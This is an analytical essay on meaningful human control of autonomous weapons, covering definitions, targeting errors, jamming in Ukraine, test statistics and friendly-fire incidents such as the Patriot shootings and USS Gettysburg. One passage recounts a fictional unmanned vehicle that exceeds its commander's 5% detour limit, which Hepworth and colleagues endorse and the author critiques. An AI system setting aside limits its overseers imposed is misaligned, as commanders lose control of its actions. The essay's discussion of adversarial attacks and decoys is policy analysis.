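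Each decision in this chain limits the ones after it. If software determines which images an analyst sees, or labels someone a combatant, the officer who approves the strike is choosing from the options the software has left. An army could require a person to fire every weapon and still give up much of its control earlier in the chain, so Ekelhof considers it a mistake to regulate only the weapons.

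Ekelhof's argument adds to the demand for control during the attack but doesn't replace it. She is mainly describing deliberate targeting, in which staff work on known targets over weeks or months. The munition in the valley searches for vehicles in unknown positions, so staff can approve a type of vehicle in phase 2 but not the particular one the munition will hit. Early decisions also go out of date. In Ekelhof's own example, fighters use a hospital as a command centre, but a week later local people may have moved back in. For similar reasons, Roff and Moyes insist that orders from higher levels of command cannot replace control over the attack itself.

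*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off in terms of prior and real-time control. People who decide in advance have time to think but know less about the situation in which the weapon will act. If they decide on the spot, they know more, provided the information reaches them, but may have no time to think it through. The paper recommends making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping real-time control for last-minute adjustments. Those adjustments are possible only while there is a communications link to the weapon.

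Van Diggelen and colleagues also ask when a machine is merely carrying out a decision people have already made. A guided torpedo clearly is. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship is a less clear case, and an unmanned vessel ordered to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat is less clear still. The munition in the valley is probably closest to the mine. They find no sharp boundary and leave the question to expert judgement.

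### Appropriate judgement and human command

The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" instead of meaningful human control. Roff told CCW delegates in December 2016 that the two demands are essentially the same, as she recalls in her history for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Both place the legal duties on people, not weapons, and neither requires continuous manual control of the weapon. Both also fit an existing distinction in US doctrine between positive control, which ensures that forces carry out authorised orders, and negative control, which prevents unauthorised use.

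She is right about most of this, but "the use of force" in the American phrase could mean one strike or a month of strikes. A commander who thinks hard before sending munitions over a whole province for a week could claim to have exercised judgement over the use of force, but could hardly claim to have controlled each attack. The two phrases set the same requirement only if those who use the American one also accept that it applies to each attack.

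"Meaningful human command" is a newer rival to meaningful human control, and its supporters mean different things by it. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argues that some events, such as a missile attack, move too fast for a person to intervene usefully, while so little happens on a long undersea patrol that people stop paying attention. She proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" that settles beforehand what a system may and may not do when nobody can reach it. She models this on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide. Commanders would prepare in simulations that slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones until a person can follow them.

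Devitt holds commanders morally responsible only if they decide freely, know the circumstances and are capable of acting on the decision. If staff pass on only the facts that suit their agenda, the commander's signature does not make the commander morally responsible. Devitt keeps most of what Roff and Moyes asked for but moves nearly all of it to before the launch, so this version of command is largely prior control.

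Devitt herself reports the main evidence against her proposal. Advance care directives have been used for more than forty years, and ample evidence shows that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition can change quickly and few conversations are deep enough to cover what happens. She replies that designers can restrict a machine, and that a machine will not change its mind as a patient might. But in the valley example the problem is that the situation changes, and a munition that keeps strictly to the directive will still follow it after the refugees arrive. Devitt also quotes Clausewitz's warning against relying on a model of war, which applies to a directive as well.

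Hepworth and colleagues take the word from mission command, a practice that began in the Prussian army some 150 years ago. The commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and leaves the method to subordinates. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this to machines. They object that control slows decisions down and depends on a constant link, which an enemy can jam. That is a fair objection to constant supervision, but Moyes and Roff never asked for such supervision.

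A fictional example in the chapter shows where command goes further. An unmanned ground vehicle is taking a wounded soldier to hospital, and the commander has told it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour, the vehicle's message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander finds out partway and approves. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as mission command working properly, because the vehicle exceeded its limit to serve the commander's purpose.

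Suppose the munition worked the same way, and the air-defence vehicles drove out of the valley towards a village while the link was down. A munition under control would stop at the boundary, but one under this kind of command might follow them, since its purpose is to protect the aircraft. Replacing "control" with "command" therefore does change what is required. Without a link, the commander can rely only on the limits, yet this is when the machine may set them aside. Hepworth and colleagues say that the machine must stay within certified bounds, and an army could make some of those absolute. If it made all of them absolute, though, command would differ little from control.

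They also conclude that machines can work from a commander's intent. Robert Bunker had earlier assessed the same question and answered "yes and no". They base their conclusion partly on the story they wrote, and they acknowledge that researchers have not yet defined what it would mean for a machine to understand a mission, or measured such understanding.

### The charge of vagueness

In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini called meaningful human control "little more than an empty box", because even its supporters had not settled what it requires. The vagueness was partly deliberate. Roff and Moyes write that "meaningful" mainly signals that states still have to define the control they want, and that the details were left open to encourage discussion and agreement. According to Roff, Moyes said privately that meaningful human control was a political concept meant to get states to negotiate a ban.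 The phrase did get states talking, and by 2018, Ekelhof reports, more than two dozen had endorsed it or something similar.

But an open term also lets states accept it while meaning different things by it. The Dutch government held that commanders can exercise meaningful control at the planning stage, which Amoroso and Tamburrini consider far too permissive for weapons that find their own targets later. About ten years after Moyes coined the phrase, Roff complained that the criteria kept changing and that she had seen little gain in clarity. So the reply justifies the term's vagueness in 2013 better than it justifies leaving the term vague now.

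The definitions of meaningful human control require much the same things and differ largely over how much of each is enough, and at what point in the attack. This is a better answer to the charge of vagueness than pointing out that the law of war also relies on open terms, such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions. Lawyers manage to apply those terms, but they have decades of practice with them that they lack with "meaningful".

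### Five conditions

Five conditions cover most of what these writers ask for:

- Foresight of effects: before the launch, the commander can predict what the weapon will do, and to whom, closely enough to judge whether the attack is acceptable.
- Knowledge of the situation: the people who decide know what is in the area at the time of the attack, and not only what was there when they planned it.
- Power to limit or stop: they can set boundaries that the weapon will keep to, and can call off the attack while that still makes a difference.
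- Time and freedom to refuse: anyone who approves or supervises an attack has long enough to think about it, and "no" is an answer they can really give.
- A person who can answer for the result: at least one identifiable person understood the weapon and had enough say over the attack for it to be fair to hold them responsible.

The first three requirements can partly make up for one another. In the case of the lone warship, the commander's foresight is so good that a radio link would add little. A supervisor who can see the situation clearly and reliably stop the dive can compensate for weaker foresight.

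The last condition depends on all the others. An army can always name someone as responsible, but if that person could not foresee the strike, see the valley, stop the munition or refuse to launch it, the army has only found someone to blame. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver, who was never in control, takes the blame for a design fault.

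## Predicting and limiting what the weapon will do

The commander in the valley has to predict who and what will be there over the next two hours, and how the munition will respond to them. Engineers can test the munition before the battle, which nobody can do with the enemy, but it responds to what its sensors pick up, and that changes with the light, the weather, the ground and whatever the enemy does to confuse it. A test range also has far fewer variables than a military operation, which Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe as an open system, in which the outcome gets harder to control with every variable that affects it.

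### Conditions missing from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers train or test a system and the conditions in which it is used. It causes errors because a machine-learning recogniser learns to identify tanks from examples rather than from a definition. Developers show it thousands of labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its answers mostly agree with the labels. It learns whatever pattern separated the tanks from everything else in those images. If the photographs were all taken from one angle, the pattern may depend on that angle.

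In late 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described tests of an experimental targeting program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program did well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from a slanting angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time, although its confidence level was 90%.

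The gap between those two numbers is a bigger problem for control than the low score. An army could set a weapon to hold fire unless its confidence exceeds 85%, but that rule would probably not have prevented most of these errors. The 25% figure is harder to use because Simpson did not give the number of trials or separate missiles that the program missed from objects that it wrongly labelled as missiles. The test is also nearly five years old, and image recognition has improved since then.

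The failure stems from a shortage of data, which better software does not fix. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator quoted in Defense One, says this brittleness appears when developers have too many images of one kind and too few of the others. Armies tend to have plenty of overhead pictures and few from other angles. Car companies can film pedestrians whenever they like, but nobody can film Russian or Chinese missiles on demand. Developers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic data generated from real images. This data can vary the angle and the light, but it can't include a modification that the enemy has not made yet.

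Conditions also change during a war. Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She describes Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises missiles, helicopters and drones by their sound. When Russia introduces a new type of drone, the Zvook team needs only about a week to record enough of its sound to retrain the software. Zvook only raises alarms, so an error during that week means a missed warning, whereas an autonomous weapon would be attacking targets before its software had been retrained.

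### Decoys and camouflage

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that the new weapons use models first developed for civilian purposes. Pedestrians do not usually disguise themselves to fool a self-driving car, but both armies in Ukraine often use inflatable tanks, dummy artillery and camouflage. CSIS says these confuse recognition software and human operators.

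The same report also claims that AI counters decoys by picking up small differences that people miss. Both claims can be true at different times. A decoy works until engineers have collected enough images of it to retrain the software, and then the other side builds a different one. CSIS finds that the models need continuous updates from the front.

An object can match an autonomous weapon's target description without being a real target. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes a US Army exercise in late 2020 in which soldiers and Marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank standing in the open on a base in North Carolina. The inflatable was the intended practice target, so the algorithm succeeded. An autonomous weapon that did the same in combat would have been wasted on a decoy, and it could have harmed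 civilians if the enemy had put the decoy next to a farmhouse.

Camouflage causes harm less directly. If the enemy disguises its tanks as lorries, the weapon finds fewer of them, and the army using it will want to loosen the target profile to accept poorer matches. A looser profile matches more of the disguised tanks, but also more real lorries.

A subtler way to deceive a weapon is an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an object or image to make a machine-learning system misclassify it. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) write in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* that until recently hardly anyone in the debate on autonomous weapons took such attacks seriously, but that maturing techniques have changed this. The alteration may look normal to a person, so a supervisor with a clear video picture may not notice anything wrong.

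An enemy can also plant false data. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a soldier in a tank aiming at a building when a normally reliable data feed reports civilians in front of it. The enemy has faked the report, but civilians happen to be walking past. The soldier's belief is correct only by luck, and the next fake report may be wrong. A weapon can likewise have a good record for reasons that have little to do with how well it identifies what is in front of it.

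### Jamming and automated guidance in Ukraine

Jamming is the best documented of these problems. A jammer broadcasts powerful signals that drown out the ones a drone uses for control or satellite navigation. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of about 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, says that friendly jamming also frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones. Hills and buildings can cut the link as well.

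Designers have repeatedly prepared for the wrong conditions. The American company Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when the enemies in Iraq and Afghanistan did little or no jamming. The X2 used fixed frequencies, and in Ukraine in 2022 it lost contact with its operators and much of its range. The company says it had warned of this. According to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, an Estonian team developed a drone specifically for the war in Ukraine, but advances in jamming and spoofing made it obsolete within three months.

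One response to jamming has been to automate the end of the flight. Most strikes use first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot steers using an onboard camera. With automated terminal guidance, the pilot still flies to the area, finds the target and locks the software onto its image. The software then tracks that image and steers the drone, even if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the software steers for only the last 100 to 1,000 metres.

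Automated guidance appears to make drone missions far more likely to succeed, but the figures come from interviews. Front-line operators told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeed 10 to 15% of the time, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. A Ukrainian official gave Reuters higher figures, in a report that The Christian Science Monitor carried, of 30 to 50% for most units and as little as 10% for new pilots. CSIS puts the success rate at 70 to 80% with automated guidance and 10 to 20% without it, and says that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on these figures.

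Some of those companies sell the guidance modules, and agreement among interviewees is no substitute for measured hit rates. The figures are also only roughly consistent. CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, but going from 10–20% to 70–80% is a 3.5- to 8-fold increase, and for a skilled pilot who already hits 30 to 50% it is roughly a doubling. The report's claim that armies now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine is at least consistent with the lower starting point, since a 12% success rate means about eight attempts for each hit. It is fairly certain that the guidance raises hit rates, because there is a clear reason why it would and pilots describe the effect too. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) quotes a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex, who said that a recent 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to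 be a tank would have been impossible without it.

"Success" here means that the drone came within what operators call a reasonable radius of the target the pilot had chosen. The figures show that software can overcome jamming and a tired pilot's shaking hands. They do not measure how often software would make the wrong choice if it selected the target.

Breaking Defense reports that of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, about 10,000, or about half of one percent, definitely had AI guidance. By November 2025, according to Hunder, Ukraine had introduced dozens of AI guidance systems, some on thousands of drones. People in the industry told Hunder that the software often still needed improvement and that its performance depended on battlefield conditions. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described machine learning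 as easiest to put on drones for predictable, specific tasks such as terminal guidance and target locking.

These drones are not autonomous weapons if a person has picked out the target, but Mex's description leaves some doubt about whether a person has. He says the system has a memory of objects such as cars and motorcycles, so if he places the marker from two or three kilometres away, it adjusts to the car by itself. If two cars are close together, the software might select the one he did not mean.

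Losing the link also means the pilot can no longer stop the attack. How much this matters depends on how much time is left. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 1,000 metres in 36 seconds and the last 100 metres in under four seconds, whereas the munition in the valley spends two hours searching.

### Other machines in the same valley

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has studied autonomous weapons since 2013. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) summarise its findings in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. One finding is that hidden interactions between systems can create unintended feedback loops. They consider this more likely with machine learning and single out swarms.

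Suppose the commander launches five munitions instead of one, and each looks for hot engines of a certain size. The first hits an air-defence vehicle and sets fire to a farm lorry parked behind it, and the second dives onto the burning lorry. Tests may have missed this interaction because the testers flew the munitions one at a time. If the munitions also share what they detect, a mistaken identification by one spreads to the other four.

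There is less evidence about feedback loops between systems than about jamming. In Ukraine, jammers have disabled systems on their own side, but this involves no feedback loop. According to CSIS, Ukraine had tried swarms only in small experiments by early 2025, so there had been little to observe. Interaction between opposing automated forces could also cause escalation, which a later section covers.

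### What tests can establish

Suppose testers show a weapon 300 civilian vehicles and it mistakes none of them for a target. If its true error rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 error-free trials give reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free trials. Ten kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three viewing angles make 120 combinations, so testing each one 300 times takes 36,000 trials. The results apply only to vehicles and conditions like those in the test, and to the version of the software tested.

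More trials can cover fog, snow and awkward angles, at extra cost, but they can't include a decoy that the enemy has yet to invent in response to the weapon. Testers can narrow this gap by running trials against the enemy's current methods. In 2024 the American company Shield AI flew its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in Ukraine against seven powerful jammers at once, and CSIS reports that it passed. Ukrainian forces then sent it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a battery of Buk air-defence missiles for a rocket strike. Company engineers were present and the trial covered only the jammers of 2024, but the conditions were much closer to war than those of a test in good weather at home.

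Test results can also overstate a system's abilities when people prepare its inputs. Breaking Defense (2026) reports on a US Air Force experiment in which one AI tool proposed plans that were 97% "viable and tactically valid". Its developers had first standardised all the data, corrected the spreadsheets and translated the written briefings into a form the software could process. The tool plans operations and does not fire weapons, so the 97% figure does not carry over to weapons. The preparation is still relevant, because nobody will prepare the battlefield in this way for a munition's sensors.

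UNIDIR's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) examined what it means for a military system to be predictable, how predictable a weapon should be, and how to guarantee this. As Spazian and colleagues report, UNIDIR concluded that a weapon's predictability depends partly on how well its users understand it and on where they use it, so the same munition can be predictable over open sea and unpredictable in a town. Announcing Holland Michel's next report, *Known Unknowns*, UNIDIR (2021) said that autonomous systems will suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) still lists poor, scarce and biased data among the causes of unpredictable outcomes.

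Anyone who has read about Ukraine can anticipate decoys, jamming and bad weather, so "impossible to anticipate" goes a little too far. But nobody can know in advance which particular failure will occur, or where and when. A commander therefore cannot predict how each strike will go, but could still estimate how many will go wrong.

### Few tanks and many cars

Suppose an area contains 100 civilian vehicles and 2 tanks. The weapon recognises a tank 95% of the time (its hit rate) and mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank 1% of the time (its false-alarm rate). If it examines everything once and attacks whatever it takes for a tank, then on average it makes

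- 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 attacks on tanks
- 100 × 0.01 = 1 attack on a civilian vehicle

so 1 attack in 2.9, or about a third, is wrong. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this weapon as 99% accurate on civilian vehicles.

The false alarms come from civilian vehicles, so the number of those vehicles matters more than how well the weapon detects tanks. Even if it detected every tank, a third of its attacks would be wrong. That share would fall to 5% if the false-alarm rate were cut to 0.1%, or if the area held only ten civilian vehicles. If the two tanks drove away before the weapon arrived, every attack it made would be wrong, although the weapon itself had not changed. Its accuracy in use therefore depends heavily on the enemy's movements and the local traffic.

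Outsiders also rarely see the false-alarm rate. CSIS describes ZIR, a Ukrainian module that can identify tanks, artillery and infantry as well as civilian cars and minivans. It gives the module's lock-on range (1 kilometre), its precision (about 90 centimetres) and the speed of the vehicles it can hit (up to 64 km/h), but not how often ZIR mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military target.

The same arithmetic applies to people. Madison and colleagues recall that US forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz in 2015 after mistaking it for a Taliban target, killing 42 people. A fair comparison between a weapon and a human crew would need the false-alarm rate of each, measured in the same place and weather.

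### How much the weapon is exposed to

The calculation for 102 vehicles extends to any search area:

expected wrong attacks = density of similar civilian objects × area × error rate

Here "similar" describes an object close enough to the target profile that the weapon could mistake it for a target, and the error rate is the chance that the weapon will wrongly attack any one such object. With 2 similar objects per square kilometre, an area of 50 km² and an error rate of 1%, the expected number of wrong attacks is 2 × 50 × 0.01 = 1. This is an average, so some searches would produce no wrong attacks and others two or three. With an average of one, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%.

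| Area searched | Error rate | Expected wrong attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km² | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 5 km² | 1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 5 km² | 5% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.5 km² | 5% | 0.05 | 5% |

Cutting the area to a tenth lowers the risk from 63% to about 10%. If dust, decoys or a new angle then raise the error rate from 1% to 5%, the risk rises to 39%. To lower the risk to 5% under those conditions, the commander would have to search only half a square kilometre. Because the commander sets the area but can only guess the error rate in the field, it makes sense to choose an area small enough that the risk would still be acceptable if the true rate were several times higher than the guess.

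The table assumes that the commander knows the density and that it stays the same during the search. It assumes that the weapon examines each object once and has enough warheads to attack everything that matches, which would take a group of munitions. It also assumes that one mistake does not make another more likely.

None of these assumptions will hold exactly. A loitering munition may fly over the same car many times. In the 5 km² area, ten looks at each of ten cars make a hundred chances of error, and if these were independent, the risk at a 1% error rate would again be 63%. They are not independent, because software that misidentifies a car once will probably do so again from the same angle. Errors may also share a cause. If the 1% rate arises because the software works perfectly on 99 days and mistakes every similar object for a tank on one foggy day, a 50 km² search has only a 1% chance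 of going wrong, but when it does, the weapons attack a hundred civilian vehicles. The expected number of mistaken attacks is still 1, so a commander who looks only at that number would miss the small chance of a hundred.

### Limits set before the launch

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* argues that an army can make an autonomous weapon more predictable by controlling the context of its use, understanding the weapon and understanding the environment. Limits set before launch mostly control the context of use. Six limits come up most often, and they serve different purposes.

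Limiting a weapon to certain types of target can reduce the number of civilian objects it might mistake for one. Few civilian objects resemble a warship or emit like an air-defence radar, but many resemble a military lorry. With a narrower target type, the commander needs to know less about who else is in the area. The limit doesn't help much against an enemy who reacts by building a false emitter or parking a real one beside a clinic, and it doesn't protect a crew that is surrendering.

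The effect of the area limit is proportional to the size of the area, as the table shows. A smaller area is also easier to check, since one reconnaissance flight can cover 5 km² properly but not 50. The limit doesn't protect the commander against whatever enters the area afterwards. It also depends on the weapon's navigation, which jamming and spoofing can disrupt. A square of 5 km² is a little over 2.2 kilometres on each side. If the munition's position could be wrong by 500 metres in any direction, the ground it might search grows to about 10 km², and the commander has to check all of it.

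A shorter search lowers the risk of a wrong attack because fewer vehicles enter the area while the weapon is searching. Suppose the 5 km² area holds ten similar vehicles at the start and a road brings in thirty more each hour. Over two hours the weapon could meet 70 vehicles, and at a 1% error rate the chance of at least one wrong attack is 50%. Over ten minutes it could meet 15, and the chance is 14%. A short search also gives small differences less time to grow and the enemy less time to respond. It does not remove the danger to whatever was already there at the start, such as the family in the barn. And if the munition finds nothing in ten minutes, the commander will want to launch another. Twelve ten-minute searches in a row carry as much risk as one two-hour search unless somebody checks the valley again between them.

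A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage without making any single attack more accurate. With 100 civilian vehicles and 2 tanks, a weapon that stops after its first attack still hits a civilian vehicle about 28% of the time, if it encounters the vehicles in random order. The cap helps most on the foggy day, when it reduces a hundred wrong attacks to one. It is the only one of the six measures that works equally well whatever the cause of the error, including causes nobody has thought of. But it has to apply to the operation as a whole, because a limit of one attack per munition does little to limit the damage when an army launches a hundred munitions.

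If the weapon is forbidden to learn in the field, the software in use stays the same as the software that passed the tests. Otherwise it could change its behaviour after a few hours of unusual data, some of which the enemy might have supplied. But a frozen system goes out of date, and distribution shift gets worse with every week of the war. Engineers can retrain it between missions, as the Ukrainians do. Each new version then needs testing again, and an army under pressure to answer a new decoy will be tempted to skip the tests.

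The last limit is deactivation, in which the weapon disables itself when its time runs out or the conditions for its use no longer hold. A munition that cannot recognise refugees will miss some changes in those conditions, but it can detect that it has lost something it was relying on. Devitt gives the example of a drone that normally identifies targets using its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If the enemy cuts its communications, it has only the camera left and may have to withdraw.

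If every drone in Ukraine broke off its attack when its link failed, a portable jammer would protect everything within a few hundred metres, and success rates would presumably fall back towards the 10 to 20% that CSIS's interviewees gave for drones without automated guidance. An army in that position is unlikely to accept such a rule in full. A narrower version would let a drone that has lost its link finish attacking the object its pilot had already locked onto, and forbid it to look for another. This would keep most of the military benefit, but nobody could call off the attack in the last half minute if the target's crew tried to surrender.

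## Human supervisors under time pressure

If the link to a weapon holds, a supervisor can still stop an attack that the commander's limits failed to prevent. Governments rely on this when they promise to keep a person in or on the loop. The value of that promise depends on how much the supervisor can learn and do in the seconds available. Air-defence crews have worked under these conditions for decades, and their accidents are the best existing evidence.

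### Why a veto may give little control

Suppose the munition in the valley sends back video and must wait for a supervisor's approval before each dive. For hours nothing matches the target profile. When the software does propose a target, it is nearly always right, and so far the supervisor's checks have caught no errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, and reliable machines seem to make it worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

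Then a match appears, and the supervisor has perhaps ten seconds. That is enough time to look at a picture and press a button, but not to radio the reconnaissance unit and ask whether any ambulances are in the valley.

The picture the supervisor sees may not help much either. If it shows a box around a vehicle with the label "air defence, 94%", the supervisor can't tell whether the software recognised a missile launcher or only the chassis underneath.

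Mistakes also have different prices. Take a ship's officer who has to decide whether to shoot at something flying towards the ship, and let p be the probability that it is a missile. Shooting is the better choice when

p × (cost of letting a missile through) > (1 − p) × (cost of shooting down a friendly aircraft)

If the officer considers failing to shoot a real threat nine times as bad as shooting by mistake, it makes sense to shoot whenever the probability that the threat is real is above 10%. A calm and rational officer would then approve many shots that are probably mistakes. This pressure is strongest in defence. In the valley, wrongly refusing an attack mostly means losing a target that the army may find again, so the supervisor can be more careful.

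According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction, even when the outcomes are equally bad. A wish to avoid blame therefore favours doing nothing, which stops the attack if the supervisor is in the loop but lets the machine's attack go ahead if the supervisor is on the loop.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the Patriot batteries were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. In March and April 2003 they shot down two allied aircraft, the British Tornado and an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing three crew members. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names one of the dead as Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook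 a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, investigated all three. Its full report is classified, but the published summary calls the Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and none did any damage. The panel also identified several shortfalls, and warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had caused the shootings of friendly aircraft.

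Identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio signal challenges an aircraft and a transponder on board answers with a code, "performed very poorly". Training exercises had already revealed this, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. The Patriot batteries were also isolated. The communication links and the means of matching one radar's tracks with another's were missing, so Patriots, radar aircraft and warships did not routinely share what they detected, although military planners tend to assume they do. A battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak.

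The panel also criticized how crews used the system. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but the crews engaged nine missiles in thirty days while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties around them.

Two of the eleven Patriot engagements that the summary describes were against friendly aircraft, even though the Patriots shot down a friendly aircraft only about once in 20,000 sorties. Friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy targets, as the cars outnumbered the tanks in the earlier example, so even a low error rate per sortie produced a large share of the engagements. A crew that trusted the software would have been right in nine of the eleven, and hesitating might have let a missile through.

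The phrase "too much autonomy", which writers often attribute to the panel, is SpaceNews' paraphrase of its finding on the Patriots. The published summary does not use the phrase, though it calls for more operator involvement and control.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes it as the first ship of its class to undergo a deep modernisation, which included its air-defence equipment. But it had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting, according to the Navy investigation quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

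The cruiser rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea on 18 December. Three days later the carrier launched its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, which the cruiser had not helped plan. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the evening from the 152-page investigation. The air wing's plan for air defence had not reached every unit. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9, the cruiser was without Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to shoot these down. This surprised the cruiser's captain enough that he called his superiors.

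As the jets returned, observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The cruiser's helicopter was coming in to land, so the ship was running its main radar at reduced coverage until shortly before the shooting. The radar plane overhead was having radar trouble. Two of the returning F/A-18 Super Hornets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew mistook them for Houthi cruise missiles.

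At 11:25 p.m. the Gettysburg fired at a jet approaching the carrier. The jet's two crew members saw the launch and at first assumed that the missile was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected just before it hit. Within about a minute the cruiser had fired at a second jet, and that missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, well after the first missile had hit and the second had missed.

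Investigators blamed the captain. They found that he had low situational awareness, that his team was unable to help him regain it, and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Task & Purpose). According to The Washington Times (2025), multiple pieces of information should have made him realize that the jets were friendly. The blame may be fair, but investigators had months to assemble that information, while the captain had to find it among dozens of other signals during an attack.

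### Machine faults, human faults and friction

The causes in the two inquiries sort roughly as follows.

| | Patriots, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine faults | IFF failures; aircraft classified as missiles | IFF failures; Link 16 outages; defects in the ship's combat software |
| Human faults | An army that trained crews to trust the software; a known IFF problem left unfixed | Procedures not followed; equipment failures not reported to superiors; no timely order to cease fire |
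| Ordinary friction | Isolated batteries; a sky crowded with friendly aircraft | An early enemy response; a helicopter landing at the wrong moment; a crew that had hardly worked with the carrier |

Some of these entries could be classified differently. The failure of IFF (identification friend or foe) in both cases was a machine fault, but people had seen it fail before. On the Gettysburg, the sailors on watch during the shooting did not know that IFF was out of order. They expected it to mark friendly aircraft as friendly, so when it did not, that looked like evidence that the aircraft were not friendly.

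The events in the friction row would not normally cause the loss of an aircraft. Helicopters land every day, and briefings often miss someone. The investigation concluded that action at several levels could have prevented the shooting, which means that many small things had to go wrong together. People on the carrier knew that night that its aircraft were still in the air, and that knowledge would have saved the jet. This is the dispersed information that Watts describes, and the network meant to spread it had been failing for weeks.

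In both cases, the weapon attacked only after a human decision. The crews had the formal power to refuse but lacked what they needed to use it well.

### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents don't reveal how often supervisors go along with a machine's mistakes, because nobody investigates the times when the machine was right. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tried to measure this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's from a few features, such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more, with ten or seven seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden.

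In each of the ten rounds, participants gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was correct. In a control condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

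Participants who received advice changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. After AI advice, people who had failed every practice round switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

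These differences are modest, and switching is not the same as automation bias, because someone who gives a wrong answer and then accepts correct advice has used the machine properly. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5, so participants had good reason to take advice.

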